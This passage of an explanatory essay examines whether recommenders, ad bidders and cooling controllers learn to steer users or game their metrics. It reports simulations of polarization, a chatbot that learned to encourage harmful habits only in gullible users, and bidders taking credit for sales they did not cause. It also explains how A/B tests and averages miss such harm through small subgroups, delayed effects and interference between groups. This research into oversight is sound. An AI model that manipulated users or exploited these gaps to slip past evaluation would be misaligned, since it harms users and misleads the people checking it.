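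Simple arithmetic explains the timing. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing item instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. If the multiplier were 1.1 (a value chosen here for illustration), each later left-wing item would gain 0.04 clicks, so eight of them would make up for the loss. Showing the right-wing item is therefore worthwhile with 20 recommendations left, but not with five. A learner with $\gamma=0$ would never show it.

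Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. This less manipulative rule earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because the Q-learner converged on polarizing users over several retrainings anyway. But deliberate polarization also earned little extra reward, even in an environment designed to make it possible. An advantage that small might be hard to learn in a noisier setting. Their learner was a simple version of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, a guarantee that industrial systems don't have.

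### Estimating the shift before deployment

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), a Berkeley-led team including Carroll, Dragan and Russell asked whether a company could predict how a new recommender would change its users. They used logs of what a platform offered people and what those people chose to train a neural network that infers each person's current tastes and predicts their next choice. They then had a proposed recommender interact with users simulated from these predictions and tracked how the users' tastes changed.

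Tastes also change without manipulation, so the team compared the result with both the tastes people had at the start and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The method flags the new recommender for a closer look if people's choices under it would have had little appeal to them under either set of tastes.

To check the method against known answers, the researchers simulated people whose tastes drift toward those they expect the system to serve well. The simulation also made people with certain tastes more predictable, which gave a recommender a reason to push people toward those tastes. Higher scores in the table mean the chosen items had more appeal.

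| Policy | Engagement at the time | Same choices, judged by starting tastes | Same choices, judged by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic policy and pushed people's tastes into one narrow region. The myopic policy pushed them the same way, though much less. Because it couldn't plan ahead, an observed change in tastes isn't enough to prove that a system is acting strategically. The penalty prevented most of the shift but reduced engagement by 30 percent, to below the myopic policy's level. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that earns its money from engagement would probably disagree.

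Those figures assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated people behave. When the team estimated the shift from logs, the method still ranked the penalized policy above the unpenalized one, but it made the unpenalized one look much milder than it was. The two scores that were really −0.08 and −1.09 were estimated as 1.28 and 2.05. A company using the method to detect problems could therefore underestimate them. The method made these errors even though its assumptions about how people choose were correct in the simulation.

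Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a system trained with reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and that real settings may differ. They also wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

### Reasons to expect little steering in practice

Short horizons are the best reason to assign steering a low prior probability. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) observes that companies often optimize recommenders for short-term success even though users stay for months or years. The unit tests suggest that such training usually leaves the incentive to steer hidden. Pinterest is one exception. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), it has deployed rewards for later engagement, including when people adopt uses beyond their established interests.

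Even with a long horizon, feedback is poor. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes long-term rewards as delayed and sparse. A large short-video platform may show someone 400 videos a day, or more than 22,000 in eight weeks. If that person then starts using the app more, any of those videos could have contributed, and the training algorithm has to estimate which ones did.

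Real recommenders also know their users less well than the simulated recommenders did, but this protects people less than it might seem to. When Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender only on their imperfect model of users, it got 15 percent less engagement than one trained on the simulated users themselves, but it shifted users' tastes at least as much. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained a language model chatbot on approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from background details and encouraged only them. But the researchers had written those details to suggest gullibility, so the cues were probably clearer than anything in a typical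 viewing history.

Some field evidence also supports the argument that matching existing tastes works better than changing them. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment that removed personalization from some users' feeds. Without it, the fifth of users who had previously seen the most toxic content viewed 23 percent fewer posts, which suggests that personalization had been serving them what they already liked. But the experiment can't show where those tastes came from, and earlier recommendations may have helped form them.

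Together, these reasons make a low prior sensible for a recommender trained on immediate clicks. They are weaker for one trained on engagement over weeks, because the main reason is then the difficulty of assigning credit, which more data and better methods reduce.

### What field experiments add

Two recent field experiments show that real recommendations can have lasting effects, which the simulations had to assume. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026). Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made opinions on current issues more conservative. It also led people to follow right-wing activist accounts,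 which they kept following after the algorithm was turned off, according to the University of St. Gallen's account of the study.

This result is good evidence that the algorithm influenced users, but not that it did so strategically. The algorithm promoted engaging posts by activists, which a myopic system would also do if people clicked on them. The result doesn't show that training rewarded the algorithm for changing anyone's opinions.

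The other experiment began as a public health campaign on a Chinese short-video platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied videos in which 28 celebrities told late-night viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in 2022, the platform gave these videos a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. Each user's boost ended after one reminder had appeared. The researchers compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the rest.

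About 18 percent of the boosted group saw a reminder to go to bed, compared with 2 percent of the others. The boosted group as a whole used the app 14.75 percent more at night during the campaign, and their night use was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks later. The effect on total use was smaller and faded after about six weeks.

The researchers think the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content, learned this from their reaction to the reminders, and adjusted their feeds. If so, the system discovered tastes rather than changing them. The feeds changed for weeks after the boost ended, mostly in favor of categories popular with fans of celebrity videos. But people also watched a larger share of what the system recommended in almost every category, which a change in the viewers themselves might partly explain. Either way, nobody had trained the recommender to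 keep people awake, and people at the platform had chosen the boost. For the question of steering, the useful finding is that one extra video could have effects lasting weeks, and that researchers could see them because assignment was random and they kept following the same users.

### The trace that steering would leave

The simulations suggest what to look for. Suppose a recommender can show a person item $a$ or item $b$. Let $m$ be the engagement it expects from an item right away, and let $V_a$ and $V_b$ be the engagement it expects afterward, once the person's tastes have adjusted to one item or the other. A system with a long horizon will choose $a$, the less engaging item, when

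$$0 < m(b)-m(a) < \gamma\,(V_a-V_b)$$

The system gives up $m(b)-m(a)$ in engagement now. If $V_a$ is higher because the item changed what the person wants, the system has sacrificed that engagement to change its user. We would therefore expect a run of recommendations that lose engagement at first and gain more later, compared with what similar people would have done under a policy that didn't make the sacrifice.

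An individual's history can't show this convincingly, because a few weeks of poor recommendations followed by good ones look just like a system learning a new user's tastes. Platform-wide averages can miss it too. If new people join every day, early losses in engagement among some users may offset later gains among others, leaving the total flat. Analysts would have to group users by the time since their first exposure to the policy and compare them with a randomly assigned group that was never exposed. They would also have to continue the comparison until the gains exceeded the losses. In the simulated political feed, a test that stopped halfway through the session would have recorded mostly the loss. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) lists short observation windows among the usual limits of online experiments.

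The comparison has to begin before the recommender influences people. Switching off X's algorithm for existing users would not have revealed what it had done to them, because they kept following the accounts it had led them to. The effect may also be concentrated in a small group. If steering raised engagement by 10 percent among 2 percent of users, the overall average would rise by only 0.2 percent.

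Ordinary exploration can produce a similar pattern, because a system may show people unfamiliar items to find out what they like, which loses clicks now but improves later recommendations. To test whether the system learned about people or changed them, analysts could adapt Freitas-Groff's idea of a common environment and move both groups to the same new recommender, with no record of their past. Any advantage from the old system's knowledge should then disappear, while a change in the people should persist, at least for a while. A lasting change might still be one they welcome, such as a new hobby.

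Steering can also leave no such trace. If the item that changes someone's tastes is also the one they are most likely to click on, the system gives up no immediate clicks by showing it. Nobody could then distinguish it from a myopic recommender by its choices on that occasion, and it would be fair to doubt that its behavior is "strategic".

Some companies keep records that might reveal a harmful strategy. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a long Netflix experiment in which one group kept the original recommender while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. Comparing the groups over time could reveal a strategy introduced by one of the updates. It would be much less informative about a strategy the original recommender had already learned, since both groups would have been exposed to it before the experiment began.

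## Why averages and A/B tests can pass a gamed result

Most decisions about production optimizers rest on experiments shorter than Netflix's. According to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an online platform may run thousands or tens of thousands of experiments a year, many lasting days or weeks. The product team then compares the two versions on metrics the company has chosen, and keeps the change, drops it or continues testing.

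The team mostly looks at differences between two averages, each with a margin of error. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a metric across users and each version has $n$ users, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

Random assignment makes the difference between the two groups a fair estimate of how the new version changed that metric, for those users, during the test. It doesn't show how the new version produced the change. A bad strategy can therefore pass if it games the metric the team uses to judge it, if it harms too few users to noticeably change the average, if the harm arrives after the test ends, or if the two groups of users affect each other.

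### A 30 percent effect that looks like 0.3 percent

Suppose a new recommender policy raises watch time by 30 percent for 1 percent of users and has no effect on the rest. It does this in a way nobody would approve, such as by targeting people who struggle to stop watching at night. If affected and unaffected users both averaged 60 minutes a day before the change, the affected users now average 78, and the overall average rises to 60.18, a gain of 0.3 percent. With a million users in each arm of the A/B test and a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the standard error of the difference is about 0.085 minutes, so the gain is just large enough to be statistically significant.

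The team would see a small gain, which wouldn't look unusual. The engineer who described music recommendations called half a percent on a secondary metric a major win. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a 0.85 percent increase in viewing time that YouTube reported from one reinforcement-learning change. Checking the heaviest viewers wouldn't expose the problem, because 78 minutes of viewing is ordinary when the standard deviation is 60.

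Many teams also watch *guardrail metrics*, which are outcomes that a change must not make worse, such as the share of users who delete their accounts. Suppose 2 percent of users normally do so in a month, and the policy doubles that rate among the 1 percent of users it affects. The overall rate rises from 2.00 to 2.02 percent. With a million users per group, the standard error of the difference between groups is also about 0.02 percentage points, so the team couldn't tell the rise from chance. The test would need nearly 8 million users per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

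If the team knew which users to look at, about 1,100 affected users in each group would be enough, and a test with some 115,000 users per group would include that many. But the team first has to find the right subgroup. Splitting the results by age, country, device and so on soon produces hundreds of comparisons, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, 200 comparisons yield about ten false alarms even when nothing is wrong. Repeating the suspicious comparisons on new data removes most false alarms, but it doesn't help if no split isolates the affected users. In the chatbot experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model recognized the affected 2 percent of users from details in their backgrounds, and a standard breakdown by age or country might well have mixed them with everyone else.

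### How a bidder learns what to pay

Ad bidding is a good place to study these problems because the reward is explicit and researchers have measured how much it differs from what advertisers are paying for.

An early reinforcement-learning bidder comes from Cai, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *Real-Time Bidding by Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*. Its state consists of the number of auctions left, $t$, the unspent budget, $b$, and a description of the ad slot and the person who will see it, $x$. Its action is a bid. The auction charges the winner the highest competing bid, $\delta$. If the bidder wins, its reward is the predicted probability of a click, $\theta(x)$, and it moves on to the next auction with $\delta$ less to spend. Let $V(t,b)$ be the number of clicks it can expect from $t$ more auctions with budget $b$. It should then bid the highest price $\delta$ for which

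$$\theta(x)\ \ge\ V(t-1,\,b)-V(t-1,\,b-\delta)$$

The right-hand side is the number of later clicks that the money would otherwise have bought. When few auctions remain and the budget is still large, that number is small, so the bids rise. In a live A/B test, Cai and colleagues found a 44.7 percent improvement in click performance over a widely used method.

The training reward is the *predicted* click rate, so the bidder will favor any kind of slot for which the prediction is too high. A live test that counts real clicks should expose that error, but not a preference for slots where people click by accident, because accidental clicks count too.

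*Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a bidder that Alibaba deployed. The bidder adjusts a single number, $\lambda$, about every 15 minutes, because learning to bid separately for each of billions of slots is hard. Each bid is $v/\lambda$, where $v$ is the estimated value of showing the ad, so a lower $\lambda$ means higher bids. The system chooses its adjustments based on seven statistics, including the remaining budget, the speed of spending and the share of auctions won. Training covers one day at a time, and the reward for each step is the total value of the slots won.

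During training with that reward, the learner tended to overspend early and miss better slots later, because lowering $\lambda$ always wins more slots in the next quarter of an hour. Wu and colleagues fixed this by rewarding each choice with the best full-day total that had so far followed from it. The problem was easy to find because it reduced the day's total, the number they cared about. If early spending had raised that total but hurt the advertiser in some other way, it would have passed the same check.

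Large bidding failures also tend to be noticed quickly because they lose money. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a bidding system at Meta where even a slightly worse policy could lose millions of dollars within hours. Meta therefore doesn't run partly trained policies on live traffic. Its learner tunes a couple of dozen parameters of an existing bidding formula offline, and only those parameters go into production. Engineers can read the formula, and it leaves little room for an elaborate strategy.

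Meta tested the tuned formula twice, for one week each time and over roughly 50 billion ad showings. Its performance metric rose by 0.17 and 0.16 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 0.05 to 0.30 percent for the larger gain. Even at that scale, the interval was wider than the gain. If conduct that Meta would have rejected had contributed 0.05 percentage points of the gain, nobody could have detected it from the totals.

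### What newer bidding systems report

*PlatformBid* (2026) calls generative methods the state of the art in automated bidding. These methods learn from records of past campaigns to produce bid sequences or spending plans that resemble successful ones. Imitation alone doesn't make them much better than the older bidders in those records, so developers have begun to add reinforcement learning.

*Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (Mou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that bids for advertisers on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. One network plans an advertiser's spending through the day, another predicts the plan's value, and training changes the planner to raise the predicted value. A planner trained this way can learn to exploit the other network's mistakes. The researchers limited this by keeping plans close to those in the records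 and restricting how sharply plans could change when the requested result changed. Without these constraints, the planner produced plans that spent too much, left budgets unused or had spending run backward.

Those failures were obvious in plots of individual plans. When the researchers removed only one constraint at a time in live eight-day tests, sales fell by just 1 to 2 percent. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the plots came from a version without the constraints. Still, someone with only the sales totals would have seen a slightly weaker bidder, with no sign of bizarre behavior.

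The full system raised sales by 3.0 to 3.4 percent compared with four other methods, in tests with 6,000 advertisers over 19 days. Sales were also what the system was trained to raise. Mou and colleagues also reported ad showings won, the return on ad spending, and cost, which had to stay within 2 percent of the comparison group's. The cost limit guards against overspending, but none of the four measures distinguishes a sale caused by an ad from one that would have happened anyway.

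*TUGB* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a bidding system at JD.com, another Chinese retailer, that trains in a simulated auction. Its reward is the number of conversions, meaning purchases or other actions the advertiser wants, reduced if the cost per conversion exceeds the advertiser's target. Several models simulate the auction, and training subtracts a penalty where they disagree, which discourages bids that look profitable only because one model is wrong. So developers of bidders expect optimization to exploit errors and try to prevent it. But this penalty would do nothing about errors in what the company records as a conversion. After full deployment on JD's search ads, advertisers' spending rose by 2.32 percent, which Yuan and colleagues count as a success. More spending within the target benefits the platform, but it benefits advertisers only if enough of the additional conversions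 wouldn't have happened without the ads.

*Expert-Guided Diffusion Planner for Auto-Bidding* (2025) reports 11.29 percent more conversions and 12.35 percent more revenue in a test run from February 7 to 13, 2025, on a group of low-cost campaigns. If customers returned some of those purchases in March, a one-week count would not have included those returns.

### Paying for customers who were coming anyway

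Advertising platforms usually credit a sale to an ad if the buyer saw or clicked it beforehand. *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2022) gives an example with two customers, one with an 80 percent chance of buying after seeing the ad and one with a 20 percent chance. A bidder that earns credit for sales pays more for the likelier buyer. But that person may have been almost certain to buy without the ad, while the other was open to persuasion. The ad's actual contribution, its *lift*, is

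$$E[Y\mid\text{ad}]-E[Y\mid\text{no ad}]$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the person buys and 0 otherwise. The conventional bidder maximizes only the first term.

An A/B test between two ad bidders can easily favor the worse one. Suppose that 8.0 percent of a shop's regular customers buy without seeing an ad and 8.1 percent buy after seeing one, while the figures for newcomers are 1 and 2 percent. Each bidder buys 10,000 showings at the same price, one per person, but the new bidder has learned to show more of its ads to regulars. The test will therefore tend to record more purchases for the new bidder, even though its ads cause fewer.

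| | Old bidder | New bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Ads shown to regular customers | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Ads shown to newcomers | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Sales credited to the ads | 505 | 749 |
| Sales the ads caused | 55 | 19 |

Credited sales rise by 48 percent, but the sales caused by the ads fall by 65 percent. Randomly assigning campaigns or budgets to the two bidders doesn't reveal the fall, even with a larger sample, because everyone in the comparison has seen an ad. To measure it, the shop would have to withhold ads from a random group of people and count everything each group bought, whether or not an ad got the credit.

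eBay ran experiments of this general kind on its search advertising. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, found that the real returns were only a fraction of what non-experimental estimates suggested, because people who click on search ads often already intend to buy. The extreme case was ads that appeared when someone searched for a brand name, which had no measurable short-term benefit. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine is probably on the way there already.

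These experiments show how large the gap between credited and caused sales can be, but they don't show that a learning system found the gap and widened it. A simple program designed to bid in proportion to the predicted chance of a sale will overpay for likely buyers from its first day. A reinforcement learner might also find other ways, which nobody anticipated, to get credit for sales it didn't cause. To show that one had done so, researchers would need to measure lift under both the learned policy and the one it replaced.

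The advertiser would reject the new bidder in the table if it knew what the bidder was doing, but a company operating the bidder on the advertiser's behalf might be content with it. *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (2015) argues that such companies may oppose bidding on lift, because it raises the cost of each credited sale and nobody pays them for lift. On the definition used here, the conduct is gaming if an advertiser runs the bidder for itself, but a bidder run by an intermediary for credited sales is doing roughly what the intermediary's contract rewards.

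### The sample needed to measure lift

Lift is difficult to measure because people's spending varies so much. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual significance level, each group needs about

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

people. Suppose, for illustration, that spending per person has a standard deviation of \$100, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. The ads cost 20 cents per person and the shop makes a gross profit of half of what it sells, so the ads must add 40 cents in sales to pay for themselves. Distinguishing 40 cents from nothing takes a million people in each group. To distinguish ads that just break even from ads that return a 10 percent profit, the shop has to detect a difference of 4 cents, which takes 100 million people per group. Few advertisers could run that test, and a small improvement from one bidder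 to the next would be harder still to verify.

Published estimates of such effects can be very imprecise. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (2026) describes a targeting and recommendation system designed to act only where it predicts that acting will improve an outcome. Over eight weeks, the system raised measures of long-term value by 7.20 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.31 to 14.09 percent. The true effect could have been negligible or nearly twice the estimate. By the formula above, reliably detecting a 2 percent effect with the same design would take about 24 times as many people, and a 0.3 percent effect about a thousand times as many.

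Companies therefore keep using attributed sales for daily decisions. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) calls experiments too sparse to replace attribution and proposes using them to correct it. This sensible compromise should improve budgets and reports, but its effect on a bidder depends on how detailed the correction is. If experiments show that half of a campaign's credited sales were caused by its ads, and the company halves the credit for every sale in that campaign, the most likely buyers still earn the most credit per ad, so the bidder has as much incentive to target them as before.

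### Harm that comes late

Moehring and colleagues explain why companies avoid long tests. It takes a year to learn what keeps people on a platform for a year, while investors look at growth each quarter. A change that people will appreciate in the long run may reduce activity at first, so the early results look like a failure and the company stops the test.

The opposite mistake lets harmful changes through. Suppose a policy raises watch time by 2 percent at once but annoys people enough that an additional 0.5 percent of them leave each month. Relative to the old policy, total watch time after $m$ months is

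$$1.02\times 0.995^{m}$$

After two weeks, the test shows a gain of about 1.7 percent. The gain is gone after four months, and by the end of a year the platform has lost 4 percent. Some analysts would miss the loss because they average only over people who still use the app, and watch time among those people stays 2 percent higher.

A test has to run long enough for the harm to develop. One day is enough to catch a policy that exhausts an advertiser's budget by noon. The sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform still affected night use after eight weeks, and a test that ended with the week-long campaign would have missed that.

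### When the two groups affect each other

An A/B test is accurate only if the new policy doesn't affect the control group. This condition fails when bidders from both groups compete in the same auctions. Suppose two groups of advertisers normally make 100 sales each. If one group gets a new bidder that takes five sales from the other, the test compares 105 with 95 and shows a gain of more than 10 percent. Total sales haven't changed, and the advantage disappears once every advertiser has the new bidder.

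*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* recounts results from Alibaba in 2018 that are consistent with this. A reinforcement-learning bidder raised purchases per unit of cost by 35.04 percent for ten advertisers that bid on separate keywords. The same method gained only 6.29 percent across a thousand advertisers that competed with one another. Alibaba's developers then gave each bidder a reward that also counted the purchases won by all advertisers, and the gain rose to 13.01 percent. The two tests involved different advertisers, so competition may not explain the whole drop. But Alibaba could see the problem only because it tested the bidders together at scale.

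Users of a social network affect each other through what they post. *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, a blog post by a former employee of an unnamed social media company, describes an internal experiment that switched off feed ranking for a small share of users for a few weeks. Those users spent less time on the platform and scrolled past more posts, and the report concluded that ranking was good. The blogger objected that ranking had already shaped what everyone posted. When an algorithm picks out the best posts, people and companies lose little by posting a lot of mediocre material, and the users without ranking received all of it.

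This is one person's memory of one report, but the objection is sound, and it applies equally to misconduct. Suppose a recommender gradually leads video makers to produce more manipulative videos. Both groups in the experiment choose from the same changed catalog, so the comparison misses much of the harm, however long the test runs. A company could instead assign whole countries or regions to different policies. That would keep the catalogs more separate, but the company would have only a few dozen units to compare instead of millions of users.

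### What long holdouts can find

Long holdouts overcome several of these problems. They can reveal harm that is too small to detect in each test but adds up over many changes. In the earlier example, a policy that raised monthly account deletions from 2.00 to 2.02 percent passed a test with a million users per group. If fifty such changes pass in a year, deletions reach 3 percent. Comparing a holdout of only 50,000 people with the rest of a large platform would show that increase at about 16 standard errors.

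From the holdout, the company would know that it had a problem, but not which of the fifty changes was responsible. It could reverse the changes one at a time, but to detect the effect of each reversal it would need the nearly 8 million users per group that it lacked.

Some companies have kept people off a whole feature for years. Moehring and colleagues cite Meta, which withheld advertisements from a group of users, and Twitter, now X, which withheld personalized feeds. Unlike the Netflix design, such a holdout can reveal what a system had already learned, at least among people who joined before the system could influence them. Moehring and colleagues nevertheless propose that the law require holdouts that freeze the current version. Companies would start a new group each year, run each holdout for at least 12 months, publish the results and undergo an independent audit. Moehring and colleagues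 also want companies to report how many people are still active after one, six and twelve months, and to survey users' opinions of the service and report the results.

The choice of outcomes matters as much as the duration. Retention is a useful check on a recommender trained to maximize watch time, because the training doesn't reward it directly. Some companies now add retention to the reward. A policy can then score well on retention by making people dependent on the app, which makes it a much less independent check. Surveys are less convenient, but they can show whether people regret staying on the app.

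Holdouts also need maintenance. If engineers stop retraining the models that serve the holdout group, that group's recommendations get worse over time and the main system looks better by comparison. Moehring and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this. They want auditors to examine both versions of the recommender and the make-up of the holdout group.

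## What operators and regulators of industrial controllers can see

Cooling plants are easier to check than recommenders or ad bidders. The operator can read an electricity meter and thermometers, and the learned controller usually replaces a program that ran the same equipment under known rules. If production optimizers often learned to cheat, someone would have had a good chance of noticing it in a cooling plant.

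Luo and colleagues' controller ran the chiller plants of a university and a mixed-use complex, and they are unusually frank about what they found when they inspected it.

### How the controller picks its settings

The controller adjusts 12 settings, subject to 59 constraints on its actions, such as an upper limit on a chiller's temperature setting. It can satisfy these with certainty by proposing only actions within them. Another 24 constraints apply to sensor readings that the settings will influence. For example, the water supplied to the building might have to stay at or below 45°F. The water temperature also depends on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs, so the controller has to predict whether it will stay within the limit.

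Ten neural networks make each prediction. They share a design but start from different random weights, so their disagreement gives a rough measure of uncertainty. If $\mu$ is their average prediction for a reading, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their predictions, and $u$ is the upper limit, the controller keeps a combination of settings only if

$$\mu+\sigma\le u$$

Suppose the networks predict 44.6°F on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The controller discards the combination because the sum, 45.1, is over the limit. It then ranks the remaining combinations by predicted energy use over the next 15 minutes, adding a similar margin so that uncertain savings count for less. About 5 percent of the time, it instead favors uncertainty and tries a promising combination for which the networks' predictions vary widely, which provides useful data for the next day's retraining.

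The building's own management system checks each instruction and can change it before it reaches the equipment. If the learned controller breaks a constraint by more than a tolerated margin, or finds no permitted combination, the old rule-based program takes over automatically. Someone at Trane then has to flip a switch to bring the learned controller back.

The alternating-day comparison with the old program ran for about three months at each site. Because one program's choices can affect the next program's first few hours, the researchers excluded data from the two hours after each handover. They also compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The savings of about 9 and 13 percent were measured against a strong baseline, since engineers had tuned the old program while preparing the sites. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the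 equipment runs near capacity and the controller has fewer choices.

### Faults behind a good score

Early versions of the prediction model ignored the controller's actions. Because the old program followed fixed rules, many settings hardly ever changed in its records, and a model could predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone. But the controller chooses settings by comparing their predicted effects, and it could not do that with a model that predicted no effect from changing them.

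Luo and colleagues found the fault by testing the model against known physics. When the building needs about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed), two chillers use more energy than one, but at 800 tons they use less. The engineers took data recorded at one moment, changed only the number of chillers, and checked whether the model's predicted energy use moved in the right direction. In early versions, the prediction did not change at all. The engineers assembled a few dozen such relationships and decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by its average discrepancy from them, even when this meant accepting a larger prediction error.

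The model still got some relationships wrong until its developers discarded the old program's data and trained it only on data from the learned controller, even though there was only about a tenth as much. The model had been unable to learn how the condenser water pumps affected total energy use, probably because the old program always ran them in the same circumstances.

This fault was incompetence rather than strategic misbehavior, but it matters for detection because it undermined every decision and the usual score did not reveal it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, criticizes researchers more generally for rarely connecting prediction accuracy to the energy a system saves. The remedy may also have reduced the risk of gaming, because the team mostly selected models for agreeing with physics. Keeping whichever model saved the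 most energy would have created the kind of outer loop discussed earlier.

Sensors also caused trouble. When a single chiller is running, the thermometer at its outlet and the one in the shared supply pipe should show almost the same temperature. At these sites the readings drifted apart, and they jumped once when someone recalibrated the chiller sensors.

The controller learned to correct for sensor errors. In one instance, the shared sensor's reading had an upper limit of 45°F, and a chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher than the shared one. The controller set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the shared reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements the controller discovered, and it was an improvement under the constraint as written.

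But suppose the shared sensor had been the faulty one, reading two degrees too low. The building would have received warmer water than its managers wanted, the controller would have saved energy, and the records would have shown perfect compliance. The controller would do the same thing in both cases because its training depends on the sensor's reading, not the water's actual temperature. An engineer could tell the two cases apart with a third thermometer, but only if they thought to check.

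The constraints needed repeated correction. Facility managers can judge whether a situation is acceptable, but they had never needed to list every rule in a form a computer could apply. The list they wrote with the engineers for this project contained conflicting rules and limits that were too tight. Sometimes the rules together excluded every possible action, which was easy to notice because the controller produced no instructions. The engineers found other errors by regularly comparing the controller's decisions with the old program's. Several times, the old program had taken an action that the new one would also have taken if a rule had not forbidden it. Trane then helped the engineers relax the rule.

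All these reported mistakes made the controller too cautious. A rule that is too strict is easier to notice than one nobody thought to write, because only the strict rule leads to a missing instruction or a lost saving.

### Why cheating would be easier to notice here

The controller produces 12 numbers every five minutes, or about 3,500 a day, and an engineer can plot them all. A cooling engineer can also easily interpret a chart of water temperatures, while an analyst who reads a list of the 400 videos someone watched yesterday learns little about whether the recommender is changing that person.

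Physical laws add checks that a social media feed lacks. A fan's power use rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a 20 percent cut in fan energy should mean the fans are running about 7 percent slower. If their speeds haven't changed, a meter is probably wrong. A controller can shift energy use from one machine to another, but the machines' combined use must still match the total at the plant's meter.

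Besides comparing averages, engineers can use the old program to check individual decisions. Its rules are explicit, so they can work out what it would have done with the same readings and look into each disagreement. Luo and colleagues used this method and found that their controller often made the cooling towers work harder to produce colder water, which saved more energy at the chillers than it added at the towers. Engineers can verify that explanation by measuring the energy use of the chillers and towers separately.

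Concealment also looks unlikely in this system. The same meters recorded every day the controller ran in normal use, so there was no separate inspection for it to recognize. And with a 15-minute horizon, training did not reward it for avoiding a shutdown a week later. The short horizon is a reason to think misbehavior was improbable, while the meters and the old program are reasons to think someone would have caught it. Both make the lack of reports less surprising, but it is evidence that the controller behaved well only because of the meters and the old program.

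Operators sometimes investigate odd behavior. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) relayed a report that during a tornado watch, the system at one of Google's Midwestern data centers chose settings that its operators found counterintuitive. On closer scrutiny, the settings turned out to be right for saving energy in those conditions. But episodes like this make misbehavior harder to detect, because operators who have seen several strange decisions turn out well have some reason to accept the next one without investigating.

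### What the engineers could still miss

The alternating-day test could miss slow wear entirely, because both programs run the same equipment. If the learned controller damages a pump on Monday, the old program uses the damaged pump on Tuesday.

Suppose the learned controller uses 9 percent less energy than the old one, but its habits wear the plant so that after a year *either* program needs 3 percent more energy than before. The test would still show a saving of 9 percent. Compared with a plant that had never had the learned controller, the saving would be

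$$1-0.91\times1.03\approx 0.063$$

or about 6 percent, before anyone paid for repairs. This is the problem of two groups affecting each other in an A/B test, except that here the groups are days. Dropping two hours after each handover removes effects that fade within two hours, and wear does not fade.

Operators would also find it hard to attribute a decline in performance to the controller. Scale, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, and cleaning restores much of it at once. An engineer who saw a chiller getting worse would have many innocent explanations to consider before suspecting the controller. To separate the controller's effect from these other causes, the operator would need years of maintenance records and several similar plants, some of which had never used the learned controller.

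The team did foresee one kind of wear, which comes from starting chillers too often, and added a constraint that let chillers turn on and off no more than once every two hours. The model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, too short a time to plan around that limit, so the researchers used hand-written rules to choose the number of chillers. They excluded the chillers' starting order from the experiment because balancing running hours takes weeks.

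Suppose nobody had thought of a similar limit for some other machine, and switching it on and off rapidly saved a little electricity. Training would teach the controller to do so. The operator would reject this behavior, whether it is called gaming or an incomplete specification. A comparison with the old program would show the machine switching more often, but a good controller is supposed to behave differently, so someone would have to know that this difference was harmful.

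### Google's data centers and newer systems

Google's data center cooling system, whose algorithm Luo and colleagues call similar to theirs, is harder to classify. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google moved from a system that recommended settings to one that applied them directly. The newer system's five-minute loop closely resembles that of the controller in the two buildings. It too discards actions it has little confidence in, and the local control system checks the rest again. Operators can switch off the AI system at any time.

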